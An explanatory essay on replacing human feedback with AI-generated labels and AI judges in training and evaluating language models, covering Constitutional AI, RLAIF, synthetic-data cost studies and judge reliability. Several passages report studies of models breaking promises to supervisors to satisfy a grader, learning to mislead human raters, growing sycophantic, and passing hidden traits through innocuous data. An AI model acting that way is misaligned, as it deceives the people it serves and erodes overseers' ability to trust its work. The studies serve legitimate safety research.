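But the paper's title overstates the case. Gemini fixed most of the problems without help, so it could detect many of them. In the test with planted errors, the model that planted the error also wrote the comment, with no user involved, so the test shows the value of knowing the answer, whoever supplies it. The 80.9% in the table also suggests that a stronger model can recognize most of the corrections a weaker one needed. If so, comments may become less useful as models improve.

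The test on real conversations uses human feedback but has a less reliable measure of success. The judge assessed whether the revision dealt with the user's comment, which a model that hadn't seen the comment could do only by finding the same fault. When people checked 63 of these verdicts, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The researchers did not train a model on the feedback, but they speculate that it contains information missing from the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training.

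One detail of their method is a better argument for asking users. Before the test on real conversations, the researchers removed comments that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the comments as generally applicable. Much of the rest probably concerned one person's tastes or circumstances, which even an expert couldn't have known. That information helps in serving the user, though it is of little use for training a model that has to serve everyone.

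### The public's claim to a say

The first three arguments concern the quality of the model. A fourth is that people may have a right to influence a system that affects them, even if their influence doesn't improve it. OpenAI accepts part of this claim when it writes that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the default behavior of ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users.

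The survey of 1,000 people was a step in that direction, but the participants had no power to decide anything. OpenAI turned their disagreements with the Model Spec into proposals and, after an internal review, adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. The more fundamental a rule was, the less likely the company was to change it. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

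OpenAI had reasons to keep control. Participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. They also did not represent the world's population, since about a third lived in the United States and all of them had to read English. OpenAI also worried that automating much of the process might leave the result without legitimacy, because people would find the automated steps hard to interpret. People could then have reason to object even if a model proposed exactly the rules they would have chosen.

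A company can reply that ChatGPT is its product and that customers who dislike it can go elsewhere. Coyne accepts this for matters such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because the developer's property rights and reputation give it a good claim to decide. But Coyne thinks the public has a stronger claim on political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but withholding the answer affects democratic debate.

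### When a model can take over

Coyne's three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) help separate these arguments. Designers can freely overrule annotators who only extend the designers' views. Annotators who provide evidence give designers a reason to believe something, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Annotators with authority give designers a reason to act because of whom the annotators represent, even if the designers think the annotators are wrong.

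A lab should recruit and check people differently for each role. If annotators are extending the lab's own views, it can test them against answers that the designers wrote. If they are providing evidence about facts, it should look for expertise. If they have the authority to decide, it needs a random or otherwise representative group, and low agreement within that group doesn't mean the work is bad, because the public disagrees too.

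The last column of the table is an inference from Coyne's definitions, not part of Coyne's own proposal.

| Role | What a judgment gives the lab | What would make the person replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' view, applied to another case | A model that matches the designers' judgments at least as well as the annotator does |
| Evidence about a fact | A reason to believe that an answer is right or wrong | A model that is at least as accurate and whose errors the person no longer helps to find |
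| Evidence about a community | An estimate of what its members think | A model that accurately predicts new surveys, with some people still needed for the surveys |
| Authority | A reason to act on the group's decision | Greater accuracy can't do it |

Applying the researchers' judgment to more cases is the easiest role to automate. When OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff. By that standard, a model that agreed with them 85% of the time would be a better choice, and probably much cheaper. The researchers would still have to judge some cases themselves to give the model judgments to match.

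The case for keeping annotators who supply evidence about facts depends on whether they improve the lab's knowledge. A pharmacist who checks doses can be replaced if a model makes fewer mistakes and the pharmacist doesn't catch the ones that remain. But a pharmacist who is less accurate than the model may still be useful if they make different mistakes. Evidence about a community's views goes out of date, so the lab needs new answers from people there from time to time, even if its model predicted the last survey perfectly.

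People's authority to decide is the only one of these reasons that still holds when a model becomes more accurate. Even if a pollster could predict every vote, an election would still be necessary, because voters are entitled to make the decision themselves. OpenAI's rule about the angry email applies the same principle to one person.

Giving people authority over the models may require very little human data, however. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a group chosen partly to be representative writes the principles and a model applies them to individual answers. A few hundred people could take part once a year while a model made millions of comparisons on their behalf. Training would require the group's judgment, so people would be in the loop, but the lab could do without most of its annotators.

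A serious objection to defending today's annotation work on these grounds is that paid annotators rarely represent anyone. Coyne sees no reason to think that a lone annotator has authority over how a model should behave. A group could have that authority if the lab chose its members randomly or representatively and agreed to be bound by their decisions. But annotation is expensive and labs rely heavily on crowd workers, so few datasets come from suitably representative groups. A lab that rejects annotators for disagreeing with its researchers also can't claim that the remaining annotators speak for the public.

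Hiring experts usually makes the data less representative. A lab chooses pharmacists, for example, because they know things most people don't, and their patients have no say in the choice. Their training is a reason to listen to them about whether a dose is safe, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how frankly a chatbot should talk to a dying patient, which depends partly on what patients want and how much choice they should have.

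Binding public decisions would make it less clear who is responsible if the model causes harm. Coyne counts clear responsibility in favor of extension, where designers keep the final say. But a lab could advertise the public's role while keeping control, so that people who decided nothing appear partly to blame. OpenAI avoided this in its survey by stating that its own staff chose which changes to adopt, so it can't reasonably blame the 1,000 people who ranked the answers if one of those changes turns out badly.

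## Can AI-generated feedback replace human feedback in training?

A lab that wants a model to make preference comparisons has to tell it what to prefer. In the simplest arrangement, people write principles, a model applies them to pairs of answers, and the lab trains on its choices just as it would on an annotator's. Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2022 to make a model less harmful, and researchers at Google showed in 2023 that it also works for helpfulness. The method is far cheaper than paying people, but there is much less evidence about how well it works for tasks that only experts can judge.

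### From principles to comparisons

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Anthropic started with a model it had trained on human comparisons only to be helpful, so the model would help with almost anything.

In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. In one example, a user asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers told it to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, then rewrite the answer to fix those problems. The new answer advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbor's privacy. The researchers did this four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

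In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one principle, and the answers labeled A and B, and compared the two answers. One principle was to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each letter, not just its choice. Suppose it gave A 0.8 and B 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should then learn a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the label had been only "A", training would have kept pushing the scores apart. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's answers became extreme. The researchers fixed this by restricting the probabilities to between 0.4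 and 0.6, which limits the gap to 0.41.

They mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as usual. Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness.

That test somewhat disadvantaged the human labels, which came from an earlier project whose workers had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Anthropic told workers to prefer answers that explained the objection, so the older model had been trained to a standard the lab had since abandoned. AI feedback is appealing in practice because a lab can change the standard by editing a sentence and running the comparisons again, instead of collecting new human labels.

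People still wrote the principles, the example comparisons shown to the feedback model and 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and they provided all the helpfulness labels. They also noticed when training went too far and the model began telling hostile users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reduced this behavior partly by rewriting the principles.

### The same pairs with different labels

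Unlike Bai and colleagues' work, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The Google researchers trained two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one with the original human labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 Large, at the time one of Google's main language models.

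Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked for each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two probabilities. If a summary gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.7.

Human evaluators then compared the trained models with a baseline that had learned only from example answers.

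| Training | Summary preferred to the baseline's | Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 64% |
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI feedback in the first two columns are not statistically significant, and evaluators chose the two about equally often in direct comparisons. AI feedback did better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

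PaLM 2 Large's labels matched the human labels on 78% of the summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in that dataset. But the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier. On helpfulness, its best agreement rate was 69%. The model trained on its labels still did as well as the one trained on human labels, probably because a reward model can average out scattered errors, though not consistent ones.

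Agreement with people also depended on the size of the labeling model, and the smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with them on only 63% of the summary pairs. But when it labeled the data for training a model of its own size, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers skipped the reward model and had a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10 during training. The grader was identical to the model at the start of training, yet evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A model can apparently identify better answers than it usually gives, so one round of training on its own grades can improve it.

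Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. They cautioned against relying on AI feedback in medicine, law and employment, where a labeler's biases could pass into the trained model and harm people. They recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in such fields, but they didn't test experts.

### Written principles in 2026

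AI feedback has since spread from preference labels to evaluation and rubric-based rewards, as Lambert recounts. Labs have also begun using their written principles for more purposes. Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models was a list of principles, which the company used in the two stages that Bai and colleagues had described.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons for its principles. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce synthetic data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude.

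The principles still come mostly from people. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, so models have begun to influence the principles as well as apply them.

A sentence in such a document can affect far more training data than any annotator can. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith worry that training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user, would teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. The three psychiatrists in the earlier study disagreed over a similar question, whether a chatbot must always say that it isn't a professional. Comparisons collected from psychiatrists would at least show some of that disagreement. When a model makes every comparison from one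 written rule, whoever wrote the rule has already decided the question, and the labels may look perfectly consistent even where experts disagree.

Labs still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic, for example, has crowd workers choose the answers they prefer, though it doesn't say how many comparisons they make.

### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same number of examples, but a lab with a limited budget can buy many more synthetic examples than human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at Georgia Tech therefore compared the two at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful replies and to summarize Reddit posts.

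The study used existing human datasets instead of hiring annotators, and estimated that collecting similar ones would cost $1.30 per example. It based this estimate on an Anthropic project that cost at least $60,000 and produced roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples.

For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model generated conversations and posts, with two answers to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair of answers 32 times, and the majority choice became the label. A helpfulness example cost about 1.02 cents and a summarization example 1.94 cents. Judging the answers accounted for nearly all of this. For the helpfulness data, it cost $1,053, compared with $16 for generating the conversations. Judging each pair only once would have cut the cost to about 0.05 cents per example, but the labels would have been noisier.

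At $1.30 each, $1,000 buys about 769 human examples. The same money buys about 98,000 synthetic examples for helpfulness, at $0.0102 each, or about 51,500 for summarization.

The researchers tested budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both kinds of data, and a budget of $13,000, or 10,000 examples, for human data only. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons using direct preference optimization. They measured each model's win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from the human dataset.

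Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, Llama and Qwen leveled off, and Olmo got worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, hardly improved any of the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues say human data needs a budget roughly a hundred times larger to match synthetic data. That estimate is too precise, because they tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, and human data could have caught up anywhere in that range.

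On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 0.59 with $13,000 of human data, but had reached 0.72 with $1,000 or less of synthetic data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate dropped from 0.41 before training to 0.20 with 230 examples. Qwen needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover its starting win rate, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 0.53.

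Human datasets also differed greatly in quality. One consists of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, which people upvote for being funny as well as useful. Training on it made all three models worse, and the usual data cleaning didn't help.

Mixing human and synthetic data almost always did worse than using the better of the two alone, and sometimes worse than using either alone. The researchers split $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic examples were so much cheaper that even the 99% split bought 9,900 human examples and about 12,700 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Llama's mixed summarization runs scored between 0.52 and 0.56. At some splits, one of Qwen's two helpfulness runs slightly beat the best human-only result, but the average didn't.

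### How far the result generalizes

The biggest problem with this comparison is that the two datasets contain different answers as well as different judgments. The summaries in the human dataset date from 2020 or earlier, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. All the models began by imitating the preferred answers, so those trained on human data learned from older and probably worse summaries, however good the human judgments were. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same answers for both, and they found no such gap. The Georgia Tech result therefore supports buying new synthetic data over an old human dataset more than it supports replacing annotators who would judge new answers.

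The measure of success may also have helped the synthetic data. The judge's instructions for summaries made conciseness a condition for winning. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other. But on summaries they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, a kappa of 0.21, so this check says little about whether the judge was right. (The reliability of AI judges is a large subject of its own.)

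The synthetic data was not free of human influence either. The models that wrote and judged it may have learned to do so partly from human demonstrations and comparisons. The price of a cent covers the computing but not whatever that earlier human data cost. A lab can fairly ignore that cost if someone else has already paid it, but it can't conclude that the human data was unnecessary.

The trained models and the model that wrote the examples were small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They acknowledge that a frontier model might write data good enough to raise the level at which improvement stops. But a lab building the strongest model of its kind has no stronger model to learn from, although the self-grading experiment suggests that it may not always need one.

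The study provides very little evidence about expert feedback. At $100 an hour, $1.30 pays for 47 seconds of work, enough to compare two casual replies but not two treatment plans. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes on a comparison costs about $17, so $13,000 would buy only 780 of them. In the study, 769 ordinary human examples achieved almost nothing. But an expert's 780 comparisons might contain information that an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't supply at any price, such as which of two plausible doses is dangerous, and none of the public datasets used here test that possibility.

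### Sending only some items to people

The Georgia Tech study mixed human and synthetic examples without regard to which ones needed a human label. A lab could instead have a model label everything and ask people about the examples it most likely mislabeled.

*AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (Pathak and Kumar, 2025) proposes a scheme of this kind, in which several small models label each output. If the models agree and are confident, their label is kept. People review the outputs on which the models disagree or have low confidence, along with those that could cause harm or depend on subjective judgment. Pathak and Kumar work in industry, at OWOW Talents and Business Optima, and their scheme is more useful as a description of the idea than as evidence that it works.

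In the Georgia Tech data, the 32 votes provide a ready measure of uncertainty. They were tied on 754 of the 105,882 helpfulness pairs, and the researchers discarded those pairs. Having a person judge them at $1.30 each would have cost $980 for under 1% of the dataset, nearly as much as the $1,053 the researchers spent on AI judgments for all of it.

Sending people the pairs a model is least certain about could still be worth it, but only if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 1,000 wrong. The lab sends the 1,000 least certain pairs to people for $1,300, a tenth of what it would cost to have people label everything. If those pairs include 400 of the errors and people correct them all, 600 errors remain, all on pairs the model was confident about.

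Those errors are also the most likely to share a cause, so they are the ones a reward model will learn. For another $260, people could check a random 200 of the remaining 9,000 pairs and would find about 13 errors. Fixing those 13 would not repair the dataset, but they may be enough to reveal, for example, that the model giving feedback always prefers the answer with more citations. Someone could then rewrite the principle or correct for the bias.

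*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes a method that combines abundant but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data and has guarantees about recovering people's preferences. Any such method needs human labels that are better than the model's. Where annotators are less accurate than the model, sending them the hard cases makes the data worse.

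### Models that learn from models

When models write the answers, judge them and then train on the results, the data can become less varied with each round. Suppose 1% of a model's answers take an unusual but useful approach. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 answers includes none of them. A model trained on that sample sees no examples of the approach and may stop producing it, in which case later samples won't include it either.

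In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced nonsense. The damage was much smaller when a tenth of the original human text stayed in the training data each time.

When labs train on model-written text, they can keep human text in the data, filter the model output, and select the better answers, so that each round adds judgment as well as copying. For some tasks, they can also use verifiable rewards, which don't depend on a model's evaluation.

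The Georgia Tech study had no repeated loop, since the model that wrote the data never learned from it, but the output was still repetitive. The researchers gave the model a different persona for each conversation, yet it kept reusing a few templates. Their filters for length, duplication and other faults together removed about half of the raw output. Olmo's decline with more synthetic data may have a similar cause, because every example came from the same small model.

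Filtering AI-generated training data can't remove traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also came to favor owls, though the sequences never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

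A human reviewer would not help here, because the numbers look ordinary. A lab can reduce the risk by generating data with an unrelated model, but labs often use their own earlier models, as Anthropic does with Claude. The lab can also test the trained model for unintended traits, but someone has to think of which traits to test for.

### Models that please their grader

During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its developers want something else. The two goals usually lead to the same behavior, so it is hard to tell which one the model has learned.

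*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate a model's pursuit of what its grader rewards from its pursuit of what its developer wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

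They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

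The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents. The grader's supposed love of honesty changed its behavior dramatically, but the leadership's supposed love of honesty hardly changed it. The pattern was similar for harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership.

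These were unreleased versions of an older model, tested mainly on coding, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The experiment also does not show what safety training would have changed. But it does show that a model can behave well because it expects a reward for doing so, and such a model may behave badly when that expectation changes.

These experiments used an automatic grader. Replacing it with a person would not remove the incentive, because a model can also learn what people reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at answering questions about long texts or at programming, but they were better at persuading people that they were right. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by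 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

Models can also please human graders by flattering them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models become more sycophantic because people comparing answers favor those that agree with them, though it notes that the evidence is mostly observational. The GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI rewarded the model for users' approval, fits that explanation.

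A person with more time, or with knowledge the model can't easily imitate, is harder to fool. Pharmacists with an hour and a reference book would catch wrong answers that people with five minutes would miss. But if the pharmacists' comparisons train the reward model, the model will still learn whatever they tend to reward, which might include a confident tone.

It matters more that some people's judgments stay out of the reward altogether. A lab could have one group of pharmacists supply comparisons for training and a second group rate the finished model. The model never trains on the second group's ratings, so a rise in the first group's approval without a rise in the second's would be a warning. This protection weakens if the lab trains twenty versions and releases the one the second group likes best, because it has then started to select for pleasing that group as well. If both groups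 share a weakness for confident answers, neither group's ratings will reveal it, and the lab will need other evidence, such as whether the doses were right.

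## Can AI judges test models without human labels?

A second group of pharmacists who rate only finished models would have to start over with each new model. An AI judge can rate thousands of answers overnight very cheaply. Whether a lab can rely on those ratings depends on how often the judge is wrong and, even more, on whether it errs in the same way on every model.

### Validating a judge

A judge can compare two answers or score a single answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out a drawback of each method. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 1,225 for fifty. Single scores can miss small differences, and they may shift when the lab replaces the judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer judges that work through explicit checks as well as reading the answer. If the answer is a program, for example, they might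 run it.

A lab validates a judge by comparing its grades with people's grades on the same answers. Suppose the lab from the medication project uses one set of answers to write the judge's instructions. It then draws 1,000 other answers at random from the model it wants to test, and pharmacists and the judge each mark every answer as a pass or a fail.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it |
|---|---|---|
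| Pharmacist passes it | 697 | 43 |
| Pharmacist fails it | 103 | 157 |

The judge and the pharmacists agree on 854 answers, or 85.4% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59). The judge fails only 6% of the answers the pharmacists accept but passes 40% of those they reject, so it makes the model look better than it is.

Many developers skip this step. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observe in *JudgeBench* that researchers rarely scrutinize how reliable judges are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most testing systems either treat the judge's output as ground truth or rely on rough fixes such as asking the judge several times. Repetition only shows how consistent a judge is. The judge that Banerjee and colleagues used to label helpfulness data gave its majority answer in 91.9% of its votes, but it could still have been consistently wrong.

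AI judges already play a large part in public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests. Three of them, with 30% of the total weight, explicitly use a language model for scoring. In one, the model only checks whether an answer matches the known correct one. In the other two it applies a rubric, which leaves more room for error.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

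Suppose a lab has a test of 100 yes-or-no questions but no answer key, so it uses an AI judge's answers as the key. The judge is right on 80 questions. Models A and B are both right on those 80, and A is right on 5 more while B is right on 15 more.

Model A matches the judge on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, so the judge gives it 95%. Model B matches the judge on the same 80 correct answers but shares only 5 of its mistakes, so it gets 85%. The true scores are 85% for A and 95% for B. The judge reverses the ranking because it marks B wrong on the 15 questions that B got right and the judge got wrong.

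Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on questions with two possible answers, the ranking is reversed whenever every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some more. Real models don't fit that pattern perfectly. When Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, supplied the answer key for the ten best models of mid-2024, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

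A judge with high agreement with the ground truth can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees 90% of the time, its errors could all favor one model and all count against the other. The first model's score would then be 10 points too high and the second's 10 points too low, so the order would be guaranteed only if the true gap were more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by about two points, and to guarantee their order, the judge would need to agree with the ground truth more than 99% of the time.

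That is the worst case. If the judge is six points too lenient with every model, the ranking is still correct. But a lab can't tell whether the errors are spread evenly across models from the judge's agreement with people, which is the figure developers usually report.

### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A lab can measure the judge's bias on a small random sample that people have also labeled, then subtract it from the judge's later results. On the 1,000 answers in the table, the judge passed 80% and the pharmacists 74%, so the judge's pass rate was six points too high. If the judge then passes 82% of 50,000 more answers from the same model, the simplest corrected estimate is 82 − 6, or 76%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

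The same calculation can start from the pharmacists' figure of 74%. The judge's pass rate was 2 points lower in the sample than in the other 50,000 answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average and 74% is a little low. The correction is that 2-point gap multiplied by a weight, which depends on how well the judge's scores track the pharmacists'. The best weight is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. Here it is 0.66, which gives 74 + 0.66 × 2, or 75.3%.

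With this weight and unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = (1 - \rho^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}$$

Here, s is the human score (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), n is the number of human labels, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores for the same answers. Without a judge, the variance would be Var(s)/n, so using the judge multiplies it by 1 − ρ².

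In the table, ρ is 0.6, so the variance falls to 0.64 of its original value. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as 1,000/0.64, or about 1,560, human labels alone. This assumes unlimited judge scores; with 50,000, the figure is about 1,545. Although the judge agrees with pharmacists 85% of the time, it reduces the standard error only modestly, from 1.4 percentage points to 1.1.

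| Correlation with human labels | Share of the variance that remains | 1,000 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1,100 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1,560 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5,260 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 10,260 |

A judge needs a correlation of about 0.95 with human labels to replace nine out of ten of them. Collecting more judge scores can't make up for a lower correlation. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no other unbiased method using the same kind of samples can beat this one.

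*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's separate error rates for good and bad answers into the estimate. These rates can differ between groups of answers, which helps if a judge is reliable on short answers but not on long ones. The method still needs some information about the error rates.

### Why the saving stops at half

Labs most want help testing their newest models, but Dorner and colleagues show that judges help least there, because these models may be better than any available judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it tests, ρ² can't exceed one half, and a corrected judge can reduce the number of ground truth labels needed by at most half.

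Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an AI judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The judge has made 100 mistakes, as many as the model. If it catches 80 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it misses 20, so its other 80 mistakes must be correct answers that it marked wrong. Half of the 160 answers it flags are therefore correct.

The same holds however many wrong answers the judge catches. The judge makes at least as many mistakes (misses plus false alarms) as there are wrong answers (misses plus catches). Misses count in both totals, so false alarms are at least as common as catches, and at most half of the judge's flags are right.

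For any judge whose verdicts correlate positively with the truth, ρ² is at most the share of its flags that are right times the share of wrong answers it catches. The first share is at most one half and the second at most one, so ρ² is at most one half. In the example, the judge that catches 80 wrong answers makes 1,000 human labels equivalent to about 1,510. A judge that caught all 100 wrong answers, with 100 false alarms, would raise that to 1,800.

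A judge that simply passed everything would also agree with the experts 90% of the time here, and it would be useless.

The proof assumes that scores are pass or fail, that people label a random sample of answers, and that the lab wants an estimate that is right on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model being tested answers correctly. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference.

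In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the best possible saving was often well below half. With pass-or-fail scores, it exceeded half only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. The limit follows from arithmetic, so it also applies to a 2026 judge and a 2026 model of the same accuracy. It applies to people too, so a crowd worker who is less accurate than the model is a poor substitute for an expert.

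### When checking is easier than answering

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it is judging. If it makes half as many, a corrected judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, by a factor of up to twenty. A lab can therefore use far fewer human labels when its best model judges a small, cheap one.

An AI judge can also save human work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge given the correct answer only has to match "one half" to "0.5", even if the question took a physicist a week. Someone still has to establish the correct answer first, but the lab pays for it once and can use it to test every later model, whereas a pharmacist's verdict on an open-ended answer applies only to that answer.

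Requests for treatment plans, legal advice or business reports seldom have a single correct answer. An AI judge that can't assess whether a plan would work may score it on length and layout instead. Dorner and colleagues cite findings that judges favor longer answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality. On such tasks the judge may be no better than the model it is testing, so a lab should check the judge against experts before assuming that it is better.

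### GDPval

OpenAI made one such comparison in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. On average, a professional takes about seven hours to complete one.

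For each task in a public subset of 220, experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more finished pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, testing one model would cost about $170,000.

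The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The tasks were also self-contained and came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to compare work as the experts did. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while they agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap is larger than it looks because a tie counts as half-agreement with a win or a loss. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from that baseline, OpenAI's grader got at most about three-quarters of the way to the experts' level.

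A judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If we ignore ties and assume that each comparison has a right answer and that experts make independent mistakes, two experts who agree 70.8% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with a single expert about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the grader was right about 74% of the time, eight points less often than an expert.

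Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. It had no internet access, could run only Python, and struggled with sounds other than speech, so they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks.

The models have improved much faster than the evidence about graders. In the original study, experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional on 47.6% of tasks. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*, according to Arora (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 set a new record in April 2026. *LLM Benchmark Watch* gives the figure as 84.9%, but it gets the model's launch date wrong by almost four months, so the figure may be unreliable.

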